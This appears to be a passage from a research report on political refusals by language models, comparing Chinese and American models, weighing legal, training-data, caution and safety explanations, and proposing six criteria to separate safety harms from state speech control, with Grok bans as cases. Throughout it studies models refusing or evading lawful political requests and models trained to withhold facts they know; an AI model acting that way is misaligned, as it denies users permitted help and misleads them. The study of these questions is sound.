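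But an even refusal rate doesn't make the refusals right. One of the two requests asked only for theoretical justifications of violence against an authority, and Gemini 3 Flash sometimes answered it by discussing just war theory and the right to revolution. A politics student might want that answer, but most of the models would have refused the request.

The study is limited because the Board picked the jurisdictions by hand and used few prompts, all in English. It also switched off the cloud providers' content filters, so its results describe the underlying models and may not match what people see in a chatbot. Some of the models already have successors. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports refusal rates for five newer models on a test of political even-handedness, and Grok 4.3 had the highest, at 10 percent. The requests were different, so this doesn't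 show that Grok has become stricter, but it does suggest that Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate of zero may not hold for other Grok models.

### Questions about Chinese politics

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) mainly compares models by where their developers are based, whereas the Board's comparison changes the country. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually in 100 separate conversations per model. The questions came from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually.

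When Pan and Xu asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time.

They also counted completely inaccurate answers, meaning those that left out the essential facts. The rate was about 22 percent for DeepSeek and 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. But the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was only 8.3 percent, within the GPT models' range. The refusals are stronger evidence of censorship, because a wrong answer can also come from ignorance.

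Censored training text seems to explain only part of why Chinese models refuse more than American ones. Chinese models learned from Chinese text, from which censors had already removed a great deal. Pan and Xu tested this explanation by asking the same questions in English. If the gaps in Chinese text were the whole cause, a Chinese model should behave much more like an American one in English, because it could draw on English sources. All the models did refuse more in Chinese, so the text probably has some effect, but changing the language made much less difference than changing from an American model to a Chinese one. Training that rewards refusal is a likely cause of the refusals that remain in both languages.

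This argument is good but not conclusive, because a Chinese developer may filter its English training text too, and then asking in English would not get around the gaps. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It found that open-weight Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, sometimes answer correctly on subjects where they usually refuse or give false answers, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. A model can't give a fact it never learned, so in those cases at least, its training must have taught it to withhold the answer.

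Pan and Xu also asked the models 30 less sensitive questions. The difference between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these, which counts against the idea that the Chinese models were simply worse. They noticed that ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was a version from before China's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023. This fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins might explain its openness just as well. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish a causal link to regulation.

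Seven of the nine models date from 2023 and the other two from 2025, and companies have since released much better ones, so the percentages are out of date. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested mostly newer models and matched their prompts more closely. The prompts asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, and matched versions differed only in the city names and the word for the government. Some versions used invented towns to check whether naming any place at all made a difference.

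| Models | Refused, China (%) | Refused, foreign democracy (%) | Refused, invented place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four developed in China | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four developed in the United States | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The Chinese model Kimi gave a detailed plan for a lawful petition in a Canadian city but pointed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese. General caution can't explain the difference, because the petition was the same.

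The Chinese models also refused 60 percent of requests to organise people, while they refused 33 percent of requests to express an opinion. They refused 54 percent of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 42 percent of requests for criticism that involved no organising. Liu and colleagues connect this to earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors concentrated on posts that could bring people together and left much criticism alone. The refusals match that pattern only partly, since the models also refuse a lot of plain criticism.

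Counting only outright refusals can miss censorship that takes the form of evasion. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23 percent of the political answers were evasions, such as advice to use official channels, compared with 2 percent in English.

Their results did not support a broader prediction that Chinese models would be especially strict about harmful political requests compared with other harmful requests. The difference was 18 points, but chance could easily have produced it, and it disappeared when they left out two of the American models. There is much stronger evidence that Chinese models treat requests about China differently.

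### Removing the politics from a prompt

Another approach is to remove the politics and see whether the model still refuses. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tested this on seven models with 3,600 politically sensitive prompts. Half came from tweets that platforms or governments had suppressed in five countries. The rest came from a collection of prompts about China, which they also adapted to other countries.

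Yadav and colleagues had GPT-4o reduce each prompt to its topics and put them into a fixed question, "Can you answer questions about…?" For example, a request for slogans urging a crowd to storm a parliament might become "Can you answer questions about protests and parliaments?" They reasoned that nothing harmful was left in the new version, so they counted any complete refusal of it as censorship.

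GPT-4o's refusal rate fell from 37 percent to 7 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 32 percent to 1 percent. The rate fell proportionally less for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs (from 26 percent to 12 percent) and for the small Llama 3.1 8B (from 63 percent to 27 percent). The paper concludes that the last two models actively apply censorship policies.

The conclusion about Llama 3.1 8B is very weak. The model gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers to 87 percent of the shortened prompts, and the calculation excludes those answers. The 27 percent figure is therefore the share of complete refusals among the few remaining answers. Complete refusals made up only 3.5 percent of all its answers.

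A deeper problem with the definition is that shortening the prompt removes the task along with the politics. If a request for a bomb recipe were shortened to "Can you answer questions about explosives?", refusals would presumably fall too, even though the request isn't political. To find out how much of the drop is due to politics, researchers would need to shorten a set of harmful but unpolitical prompts in the same way and compare the two drops.

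The refusals that remain are also ambiguous. Under this definition, a crude safety rule triggered by the word "genocide" would count as censorship even if no government wanted it, while a model that agrees to take questions on Tibet and then refuses every one of them would pass. The test probably detects over-refusal on political subjects, which is worth measuring, but "censorship" is too strong a word for that. Pan and Xu use the word only for restrictions that a government requires. Their definition is clearer, but censorship in that sense is much harder to prove.

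Yadav and colleagues also tried to erase the concept of politics from a model's internal representation of a prompt while leaving the rest, including any harmful content, in place. Llama 3.1 8B then refused 15 percent of the original prompts, down from 63 percent. This is closer to the right experiment, but when they did the same to LlamaGuard 3, a safety filter, it stopped producing usable output, so the procedure may remove more than politics.

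In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's refusals with those of its American rivals. They call censorship "global" if all the models refuse a prompt and "local" if only R1 does. Global censorship is mostly ordinary safety. The distinction was needed because many prompts in a public collection on China, apparently the same one Yadav and colleagues used, were harmful in themselves, and one of OpenAI's models refused about 83 percent of the collection. After removing every prompt that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, Naseh and colleagues still had about 10,000 that R1 censored.

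Only 2.7 percent of R1's censored answers were explicit refusals. The rest were ready-made statements praising China, given without the visible reasoning R1 normally writes first. These answers came from copies that people ran on their own computers, so a filter on DeepSeek's website can't have caused them.

Agreement among companies is a doubtful standard for safety. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick all refused most of the Board's requests for a flyer against Xi. If researchers used those three as the reference models, they would count a refusal to criticise Xi as ordinary safety.

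Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, avoided this problem by considering whether the content was true. They work for pattrn.ai, which monitors propaganda by authoritarian states, and their benchmark tests whether models will write social media posts that spread it. They also asked for posts based on harmless claims and on well-founded claims critical of China. With one exception, Chinese models were 55 to 78 percentage points less likely to write up the critical claims than comparable harmless ones. Concern about false information can't explain this gap, because the critical claims had a factual basis. Many of the models that best resisted propaganda also refused harmless political posts, so a good score can partly reflect avoidance of politics.

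### What models absorb from state media

A government's influence over training text can also reach foreign models, as Ball and Hackemann noted. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traced this influence through six connected studies, five of them on China.

Researchers searched a large public set of training text for wording from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the total, which is roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the material in the training data.

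Companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it. They gave commercial models the first half of phrases typical of Chinese state media, and the models completed 3 to 10 percent of them. This suggests that the training data for GPT and Claude models included such text.

The third study comes closest to showing cause and effect. The researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, a model with little Chinese in its original training data, on scripted news. After only 6,400 articles, it answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect, so the scripting seems to have an influence beyond that of the language.

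The fourth and fifth studies compared answers from commercial models in Chinese and English. Human raters, who didn't know which was which, found GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time. When the questions weren't about China, the raters chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as they would by chance. The pattern also appeared with questions that real users had asked. The last study compared 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language tended to favour its government, compared with their answers in English.

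That last result is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from the rest in many other ways. The researchers also can't know how closely the extra training they gave a small model resembles what OpenAI or Anthropic does. But the six studies support one another fairly well, and the team got similar results when it repeated three of them on newer models.

The paper measures how favourable a model's answers are, not whether it answers. It shows that state media can make those answers more favourable to a government, but not that it can make a model refuse to write a flyer.

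### Four possible causes

These studies leave at least four explanations for a political refusal. A law may require it. The model may have picked it up from its training text. The company may want to avoid controversy or legal trouble. Or the company may have trained the model to protect users, and a protester can get hurt. Each one predicts something different:

| Cause | What it predicts | What would count against it |
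|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | Refusals match what a regulator tests for and increase when the rule takes effect | Companies outside the regulator's reach produce the same refusals |
| Absorbed text | Answers change with the language, and the tendency exists before any training to refuse | The early model answers freely and only the finished one refuses |
| Company caution | The model avoids controversial requests on every side, and a change of company policy changes its behaviour | The model criticises some leaders freely and refuses others who are no more controversial |
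| Concern for users' safety | Refusals concentrate on risky acts and fall when the user is somewhere safe | The model still refuses when the user is in no danger |

The legal mandate best explains the basic pattern of refusals in Chinese models. A developer has to show the regulator that its model refuses certain political questions, and Chinese models are far stricter about China than about anywhere else. But the mandate doesn't fully explain how much they refuse. Three of the four Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested correctly labelled political criticism as involving no organising 95 percent of the time, but often refused to help with it anyway. Companies' caution about the government's unseen tests has probably added to the refusals that the law requires. Liu and colleagues can't rule out that ordinary safety training or the training text also contributed.

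American models' refusals are harder to explain, because these models don't need Beijing's approval but also refused more often when a request concerned China. No study described here found a government request behind any of their refusals. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, a report for Fortune, Osmonbekov (2026) points out that neither the Oversight Board nor the *Nature* paper shows deliberate manipulation by Beijing. Meta declined to comment to Fortune, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

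Absorbed propaganda doesn't explain Llama 4 Maverick's behaviour very well. When it answered the Board's question about whether users should support the authorities in restrictive countries, it always said no and nearly always cited human rights. Yet it refused every request for a flyer against Xi. A model that had absorbed Beijing's view of Xi would be unlikely to do both. It could, however, have absorbed associations from accurate reporting. News stories about people arrested for insulting the Thai king are accurate and critical of the law, but a model trained on thousands of them may learn to associate criticism of the king with crime. The Board thinks some of the weaker differences may come from such associations and the more consistent behaviour probably comes from later training.

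Company caution explains GPT-5.2 quite well, because the model refused at the same rate everywhere. It explains Claude Sonnet 4 only if Anthropic was more nervous about Xi than about Trump, who is at least as controversial and leads the country where Anthropic is based. Companies might instead be nervous about particular laws, since all six developers in the Board's study tell their users to obey local law, but that would not explain why Claude Sonnet 4 refused to produce flyers against Lai.

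Some evidence suggests that refusals reflect concern for users' safety. Most models in the Board's study refused requests for flyers more often than requests for poems, and a person carrying a flyer at a protest is easier to arrest. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57 percent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for permissive countries. These explanations are unreliable, but Liu and colleagues' estimates also support this reading. They imply that American models refused about 22 percent of requests to organise against a government and 8 percent of requests to organise in support of one, and opponents of a government usually face more danger than its supporters.

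However, Turkey prosecutes people for insulting the president, and two models wrote every flyer against Erdogan. A concern for safety that applies to Thailand but not Turkey is at best inconsistent. It could also be misplaced. The Board gives the example of people in Brisbane who want to demonstrate about events in China or Saudi Arabia. This is legal in Australia, so refusing to help them protects nobody from arrest. The Board sent its requests from Australia, but this wasn't in the prompts and the models probably had no way of knowing it, so the results don't show how a model would treat a user it knew to be safe.

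The four causes can also work together. A company may fear the headlines if police arrest a user over a flyer its model wrote, and that fear combines caution with concern for the user. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* makes a similar point about region. A developer's location affects the training text, the languages a model supports and the moderation rules, and outsiders find these hard to separate.

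### Evidence that would separate the causes

The easiest experiment would test whether concern for users' safety explains the refusal. A researcher could ask for the flyer against the Thai king in three versions: one with no location, one from a user in Bangkok and one from a user in Brisbane who plans to stand outside the Thai consulate. Refusing only the user in Bangkok would make this explanation much more plausible, while refusing all three equally would make it doubtful. The researcher should repeat the test with a king whose country doesn't punish insults to him, to check whether the model refuses requests about consulate protests in general.

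A second experiment would compare the stages of a model's development. For some open-weight models, developers publish both the finished version and an earlier one that hasn't been trained on preferred answers. If the earlier version discusses the 1989 protests accurately and the finished one refuses, the training text isn't the main cause of the refusal. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses DeepSeek-R1 to show how open weights help researchers separate what a model has learned from what an outside filter blocks. Researchers can't make that distinction with closed models such as GPT or Claude.

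Open weights also let researchers examine a model's internal workings. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified one internal feature in DeepSeek-R1 and another in Qwen3 that appear to represent alignment with the Chinese government, and designed a test of how each affects answers to 30 sensitive questions. Such work may show which part of a model produces a refusal, but it would not show whether the developer put that part there to satisfy a regulator.

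Researchers could test whether a country's new rule causes refusals by running the same matched prompts on every new model for several years, before and after the rule is adopted. If refusals about that country rise only in models that the rule covers, the rule is the likely cause. Pan and Xu's comparison of ChatGLM with later Chinese models is a rough version of this test, with only one early model. A proper version would need several models from before and after the change, preferably from the same companies, and a group of models that the rule doesn't affect.

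The most direct evidence is in the companies' files. The instructions to the people who judged a model's answers, the example refusals used in training and any letters from officials would show whether somebody asked for a refusal and what reason they gave. The Oversight Board wants companies to disclose government requests of this kind. Without such records, an outside tester can show that a model refuses to write flyers about Xi and agrees to write them about Charles III, but can only estimate how likely it is that a government was involved.

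## Criteria for telling a safety harm from protected dissent

Reading the written rules is a better way to tell safety from state speech control than testing what a model refuses. Anyone can read a rule and work out whom it protects, but an outside tester can rarely prove why a model refuses something.

The six criteria below are for judging rules that a state imposes on a model, whether in a statute, a test question bank or a purchasing contract. Most have a source in human rights law or American case law, but the set is a synthesis that no court or treaty body has adopted.

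1. Causal path: whoever wrote the rule can trace the steps from the model's output to an injury.
2. People's interests: the rule protects people, not the reputation of a state, party or leader.
3. Swap: the verdict stays the same when the target or the political side changes.
4. Falsity: a false statement counts as harm only if it concerns a checkable fact, the speaker knows it is false, and it would do specific, serious harm.
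5. Added risk: the output makes injury more likely than it would be with what is already available.
6. Milder measures: nothing less restrictive would work.

A safety rule should meet all six criteria, although the falsity criterion applies only where untruth is the reason for the rule. A rule that adds little protection, or that a milder measure could replace, may just be a badly designed safety rule that causes over-refusal. A rule that shields a leader's reputation, or treats the same speech differently depending on its target, is more likely to be state speech control. A company can still refuse more than the criteria justify, as a newspaper can turn down a letter, but it shouldn't describe the extra refusals as safety measures.

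### Tracing the injury

The causal criterion comes from the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which expects a state to show a direct link between the expression and the threat. A poison recipe meets this criterion because someone can follow it and poison another person. Speech accused of "harming the national image" does not, because its direct effect is that a reader thinks less of the country. An official could argue that foreigners would then invest less and a factory would close, but any statement can be linked to harm through enough intermediate steps.

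Many company rules would fail this criterion too. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), writing for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, compared eight AI companies' usage policies with human rights law. Seven had rules on hate speech, but none explained what legitimate aim those rules served. DeepSeek's policy bans content that is "offensive" or "vulgar", words that describe a reader's reaction rather than an injury.

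Incitement is the main difficulty, because it harms people by persuading other people. A call to attack a minority works only if its audience agrees with it, whereas instructions for making a weapon work whatever the reader thinks of their author. If persuasion always counts as a cause of harm, a government can link almost any criticism to violence, because some people who read that ministers are corrupt will protest, and a few protests turn violent. But a rule that never counts persuasion would treat a man who tells an armed crowd to burn down a house tonight as harmless.

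When harm would come about through political persuasion, the criteria should also require that violence be likely and so imminent that nobody has time to answer the speaker. *Brandenburg* and the Johannesburg Principles already require this, while the Rabat plan treats it only as one factor. A stored test prompt has no real crowd, so testers would have to specify the crowd, the place and the time in the prompt. Without such details, they should probably treat a request for a fierce political speech as a request for protected advocacy.

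This lets some dangerous material through. Propaganda that describes a minority as vermin can prepare people for a massacre months in advance, and a model could write it in bulk. Article 20 of the Covenant covers some of this material because it also applies to incitement to discrimination and hostility, but a government can't use it to protect its ministers.

### Whose interest the rule protects

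ARTICLE 19's *Freedom of expression implications of the Federal Court decision in Heidy Quah* (2026), an analysis of a Malaysian ruling, puts the second criterion most clearly. States may restrict speech to protect the reputations of individuals and sometimes groups, but not those of institutions, religions, ideas or symbols.

A defender of the state might reply that people depend on institutions. Savers lose money if nobody trusts the banks, and soldiers die if an army's secrets leak. Restating a rule against harming an institution in terms of the people it protects shows which parts of the rule to keep. For example, "do not harm the army" becomes "do not reveal where soldiers are sleeping", which is a good rule and no longer protects the army's honour.

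A prime minister has the same right as anyone else not to be depicted in fake pornography and to sue over a false accusation of murder, but no right to extra protection. The United Nations Human Rights Committee says laws should not set heavier penalties solely because of who the insulted person is.

Elections are a harder case because the individual victims can't be identified. Suppose a message with the wrong polling date reaches 100,000 people, 5 percent believe it, and 60 percent of those would otherwise have voted. The message then deprives 3,000 people of their votes. That injury is spread across many people, but it is still an injury to voters. The committee even accepts that, to protect elections, a state may restrict opinion polls just before the vote.

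A rule about elections should explain how someone would lose their vote, or cast it under threat or deception. Reduced confidence in the electoral commission is not enough to show harm, because the commission may not deserve that confidence.

### Swapping the target

The swap applies viewpoint neutrality, and researchers can run it with matched prompts. Sometimes a rule's wording is enough to show that it fails, as with the American purchasing order, which names only one side's ideas as dogma.

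A rule can pass the swap and still fail the second criterion. A ban on criticising any head of state treats every king and president alike, but it protects rulers from their critics. A ban on protest flyers can also apply to all parties and still hurt the opposition most, since ministers can get on television. One of the swaps should therefore exchange the government and its critic. Singapore's falsehood law fails this version because an opposition politician can't order a minister to post a correction.

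Treating both sides identically can also be a mistake. If mobs are attacking mosques this week and leaving churches alone, a call to burn a mosque is more dangerous than a call to burn a church. A fair swap changes the side but keeps the danger the same. This is hard with real countries and rulers, so different treatment after a swap is a good reason to demand an explanation but doesn't prove bias. A regulator can explain the difference by citing the attacks on mosques, provided the rule would also protect churches if mobs attacked them.

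### When falsity counts

The falsity criterion requires a checkable fact, which excludes opinions and predictions; knowledge that the claim is false, which excludes honest mistakes; and serious harm, which excludes lies like Xavier Alvarez's claim to have received a medal. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also start from the position that disinformation is protected speech in principle and that a state needs an exceptional reason to restrict it.

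China's standard shows what can happen when a definition of harm isn't tied to a checkable fact. In CSET's translation, it directs companies to bring their models' answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Researchers can check the science, but mainstream perception is only what most people believe, or what officials say most people believe.

A model has no knowledge in the legal sense, but the user often knows that a statement is false, so a knowledge requirement can still apply. The request can reveal this, as when somebody asks for a convincing message with the wrong date in it. If nobody means to deceive, a false answer is better treated as a product defect. A regulator can require a medical chatbot to give correct doses without listing forbidden falsehoods.

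Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also distinguish questions from requests for help writing a post. If a user asks whether Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory in China, the model can reasonably give the best available information or a range of views. If the user wants a post arguing that it did, a refusal restricts what the user can say and needs a stronger justification.

Like the British offence, the knowledge requirement excludes rumours spread by people who sincerely believe them. This gap is acceptable mainly because a dangerous rumour can meet the imminence test without proof that it is false or that its author knew it was.

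### How much the model adds, and what else would work

Researchers can measure the risk a model adds by comparing it with an ordinary web search, a comparison that red-teaming exercises usually leave out. If 10 in 1,000 would-be poisoners succeed without the model and 11 succeed with it, the model has added little risk. If 30 succeed with it, the risk has tripled.

The acceptable amount of added risk depends on the harm. An extra one-in-10,000 chance of an epidemic that kills a million people means 100 expected deaths, while the same extra chance of a burglary hardly matters. Governments can therefore act on weaker evidence when the harm is enormous and irreversible. Because an official could exploit this by claiming that a cartoon might start a civil war, the causal path to the harm has to be established before its severity is considered.

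One problem with this criterion is that availability changes. Once a careless company releases a model that gives out the recipe, every other company can argue that its model adds nothing. The comparison should therefore exclude other models that break the same rule. Some injuries also don't depend on information. A new fake nude injures the woman it shows even though the internet is full of fake nudes.

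The last criterion is the necessity part of the three-part test. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues apply a version that a UN expert proposed for internet companies. Under it, a company must consider tools that don't restrict speech, choose the one that interferes least, and show that it works. For a chatbot, milder tools include a correction beside the answer, a watermark, help with part of the request, or access limited to verified researchers. OpenAI has introduced a training method called safe completions to reduce outright refusals.

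A requirement to use the mildest measure should count only alternatives that would work about as well and in time. Otherwise it would rule out every restriction, since someone can always imagine a milder one. Prosecution after the fact, for example, cannot bring back a murder victim or recall a released virus. AI refusals are less mild than they look because, although they send nobody to prison, they can affect millions of users at once without their knowing that a rule caused it. Judgments of how mild a measure is should therefore consider its reach and visibility as well as its severity.

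### Six hard cases

Instructions for making a dangerous virus spread more easily are the clearest case of a safety harm. They could lead fairly directly to injury, the victims could belong to any political party, and the user's politics make no difference. How much a model adds is less certain. Companies' tests in 2025 could not rule out that models give novices real help, which is weaker than showing that they do. That still seems enough to justify a restriction, given the damage one success could do. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a milder measure, but one careless supplier could defeat it. The restriction should cover only practical steps, because a student who asks why some flu strains spread faster than others deserves an answer.

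The protest flyer against the King of Thailand fails most of the criteria for a safety harm because it threatens only a ruler's standing. The risk that the police would arrest the protester is a better reason to refuse, but the state would cause that injury. If a government's own punishments counted as harm, it could make any criticism unsafe by jailing critics. A warning about the law would also protect the protester better than a refusal, because after a refusal she could easily write the flyer herself without knowing the risk.

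A cloned voice giving a false polling date meets all six criteria. Suppose that, two days before an election, a user asks for a recording in which the head of the electoral commission says voting has moved to the following week. Anyone can check the date, the user almost certainly knows it is wrong, and people would lose their votes. An impressionist could do the same, but a model can produce a convincing version for every district in an afternoon, and an official correction may not reach everyone in time. The model may not have the right date, so a more practical rule would stop it from cloning an official's voice without permission, whichever party stands to gain.

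Labelled satire of a prime minister should be allowed. A video of her in a chicken costume, singing about her broken promises, contains no factual claim that a viewer could mistake for news. It may hurt her feelings and her poll ratings, but neither is a safety harm. The best argument against allowing it is that people will cut off the label and share the clip as real. That could matter if she appeared to be announcing a war, but it hardly matters for the costume video. A mark across every frame would also be a milder response than refusal. A sexual fake of her should be refused even if labelled, just as it would be for anyone else.

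A rumour naming a suspect during a riot is a harder case. Suppose a mob is looking for the man who stabbed several children, the police have not named anyone, and a user asks for a post with a neighbour's name and address. The falsity criterion is little use here, because nobody can check the claim yet and the user may sincerely believe it. But the post would be dangerous even if it were true, since the mob might kill the neighbour whether or not he is guilty. The case for refusing therefore depends on how imminent the violence is and on the neighbour's interests. If the rumour has already spread widely, one more post adds less danger, though a street address could still add a lot. The model can leave out the name and address and still help the user write about the attack. The restriction should end when the riot does, or it would start to cover ordinary crime reporting.

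Whether a model should help with a true but damaging leak depends on who would be hurt. If a leaked memo shows that a minister knew a bridge was unsafe, summarising it damages only the minister and may save drivers' lives. If the same file names police informants, publishing their names could get them killed. A model can summarise the memo and leave out the names, which withholds less than refusing the whole request. Once newspapers have printed everything, a refusal protects almost nobody. A leak that weakens a government's position in peace talks is a less clear case, because the harm is indirect but could be a war.

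### Grok in Turkey, Indonesia and Malaysia

Three governments have restricted Musk's chatbot Grok for reasons that the criteria separate fairly well.

In July 2025, after a temporary loosening of its filters, Grok answered Turkish users with vulgar abuse of President Erdogan, the republic's founder Atatürk, and the Prophet Muhammad. According to Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*, an Ankara court ordered 50 posts blocked on 9 July, citing national security and public order. X deleted some and hid the others from users in Turkey. A later order against Grok's whole X account had not taken effect when Bianet reported it. Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses* also reported a nationwide ban, but that order never took effect.

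Indonesia blocked Grok altogether on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia did the same a day later, according to Ng and Tarigan's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). Both acted because people were using Grok to make sexual images of real women and children. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X confirmed that it had added safeguards (Bernama, *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok*, 2026). Indonesia restored access on 1 February, subject to conditions described in the Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026).

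| Criterion | Turkey, July 2025 | Indonesia and Malaysia, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal path | Weak: officials cited public order, but the known complaint is insult | Strong: the image humiliates the person it shows |
| People's interests | Fails: a president's dignity, a dead founder and a religion | Mostly passes: women and children, with public morals mixed in |
| Swap | Fails: the law has a separate offence for insulting the president | Passes, as far as the stated reasons show |
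| Falsity | Not the reason given | Not the main reason; the victims' lack of consent matters more |
| Added risk | Little: anyone can swear at a politician | Considerable: fast, easy, and built into a social network |
| Milder measures | Fairly narrow: 50 posts | Doubtful: the whole chatbot |

Turkey's order was much narrower than the other two, yet it is the one that looks like state speech control, so the amount a government blocks is a poor guide to its motive. Turkey defends its insult law as protecting the dignity of the president's office, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025), but an office cannot suffer emotional or physical harm. The law allows up to four years in prison. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) notes that a court fined a journalist for insulting the president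 that same month.

Turkey had some grounds for concern about Grok, which was also producing antisemitic content and praise for Hitler around that time. An order against incitement to hatred would have been much easier to defend. Poland was also concerned about Grok and wrote to the European Commission, according to Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026), a collection of reports on the chatbot.

Malaysia and Indonesia had better reasons for their blocks, but they mixed safety with decency. Berry (2026), in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*, quotes the Malaysian regulator's complaint about images that were "obscene", "indecent" and "grossly offensive" as well as non-consensual. Only the lack of consent identifies a victim. VnExpress' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* notes that Indonesia also bans obscene content online. Lowy Institute's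 *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance* argues that the governments acted to protect safety and rights, not religious morality, partly because other religious countries did nothing so drastic. That seems broadly right. The lack of consent was enough to justify the blocks, whereas indecency alone would not have been.

The case for the blocks is weakest on whether milder measures would have been enough. Malaysia did try some first. TechNode Global (2026) reports that the regulator sent notices on 3 and 8 January, and that X's replies relied mainly on users reporting images, which doesn't help much once an image has spread. But the regulator waited only eight days after its first notice before imposing the block, and Newswav's *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* puts its count of reports and complaints at just 17. Many victims may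 never have known about the images, so the count is a poor measure of how many there were.

A block on image editing alone would have left people free to use the chatbot for writing. Internet providers can't easily block one feature of an app, but the governments could have demanded that X switch it off in their countries. Britain investigated without blocking anything. Masnick and Bode, at Techdirt, describe arrests of people who had used Grok to make child abuse images. Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon have sued Musk's companies. The lawsuits leave the chatbot available to everyone else, but they came ten months after the blocks, too late to stop the images in January.

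In Malaysiakini, Malaysia's Centre for Independent Journalism, a press freedom group, supported the block on Grok as necessary and proportionate in this instance. It also wanted a clear timetable, because an indefinite block would cut people off from lawful uses. The blocks lasted only 12 and 22 days. It is less clear whether they worked, since IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit fakes were still on Grok. The governments may have lifted the blocks too early, or blocking may have been the wrong tool.

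Malaysia's legal basis is more worrying than its decision. The regulator relied on section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, which ARTICLE 19 says the authorities have also used against satire and criticism of the government. In February 2026, Malaysia's highest court upheld the section's ban on "offensive" messages sent with intent to "annoy" and added that the section can cover attacks on the monarchy's constitutional role. If Grok insulted the Malaysian king, the regulator could send X the same kind of notice and then block the chatbot, and that block would fail the criteria for the same reasons as Turkey's. The criteria have to be applied to each use of a law, because a law that has been used legitimately can still be used against dissent.

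### The eight core-values items

China's standard requires companies to test their models for eight kinds of content that violate core socialist values. None of the eight passes as written, but some could pass with small changes. The first column uses CSET's translation, shortened in places.

| Item | What could count as a safety harm | What is protected or disputed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system | A call for an imminent armed attack | Calls for free elections or another economic system | Fails |
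| Endangering national security and national interest, harming the national image | Revealing where troops are | Criticism of the country or its policies | Split: part of security passes, image fails |
| Separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability | A call for imminent violence | Peaceful support for independence, or a strike | Fails |
| Terrorism or extremism | Help with an attack | Radical opinions; "extremism" has no definition here | Terrorism passes if narrowed |
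| Ethnic hatred | Incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence | Insults that fall short of incitement | Closest to passing |
| Violence, obscenity or pornography | Child abuse images, sexual fakes, imminent violence | Violent novels, pornography made by consenting adults | Split |
| False and harmful information | A knowing lie that costs people votes or lives | Honest mistakes, satire, contested history | Fails, but repairable |
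| Other content that the law prohibits | Depends on the other law | Depends on the other law | Nobody can judge it alone |

The items on subversion and separatism fail the swap test because they build in the government's own position. A call for Taiwan's independence counts as separatism, but a call for its unification with China doesn't. The United Nations committee says that a state may never use the permitted restrictions to silence advocacy of multi-party democracy or human rights. If the drafters limited these two items to imminent violence, the rule would be reasonable, but it would no longer mention socialism or unity.

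The standard's section on the rights of other people is much better drafted than its section on core values. All seven of its items refer to "another" or "others", as in endangering another person's health or using their likeness without permission, while none of the eight core-values items does.

The standard also requires each company to write its own procedures for identifying the risks. A company could therefore define "extremism" as practical support for violence and exclude radical opinions. But this would be risky, because the company doesn't know how the regulator defines the word in its tests.

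People who accept all six criteria could still disagree about several of these verdicts. An American lawyer would probably strike out most of the item on ethnic hatred, whereas a German one might keep nearly all of it. People disagree about pornography within countries as well as between them. Some would keep it on the list to protect performers or children, and others would say that age checks are a milder measure. In the item on false information, "harmful" could mean serious injury or anything that officials dislike. If it means serious injury, the item needs only a knowledge requirement and a checkable fact.

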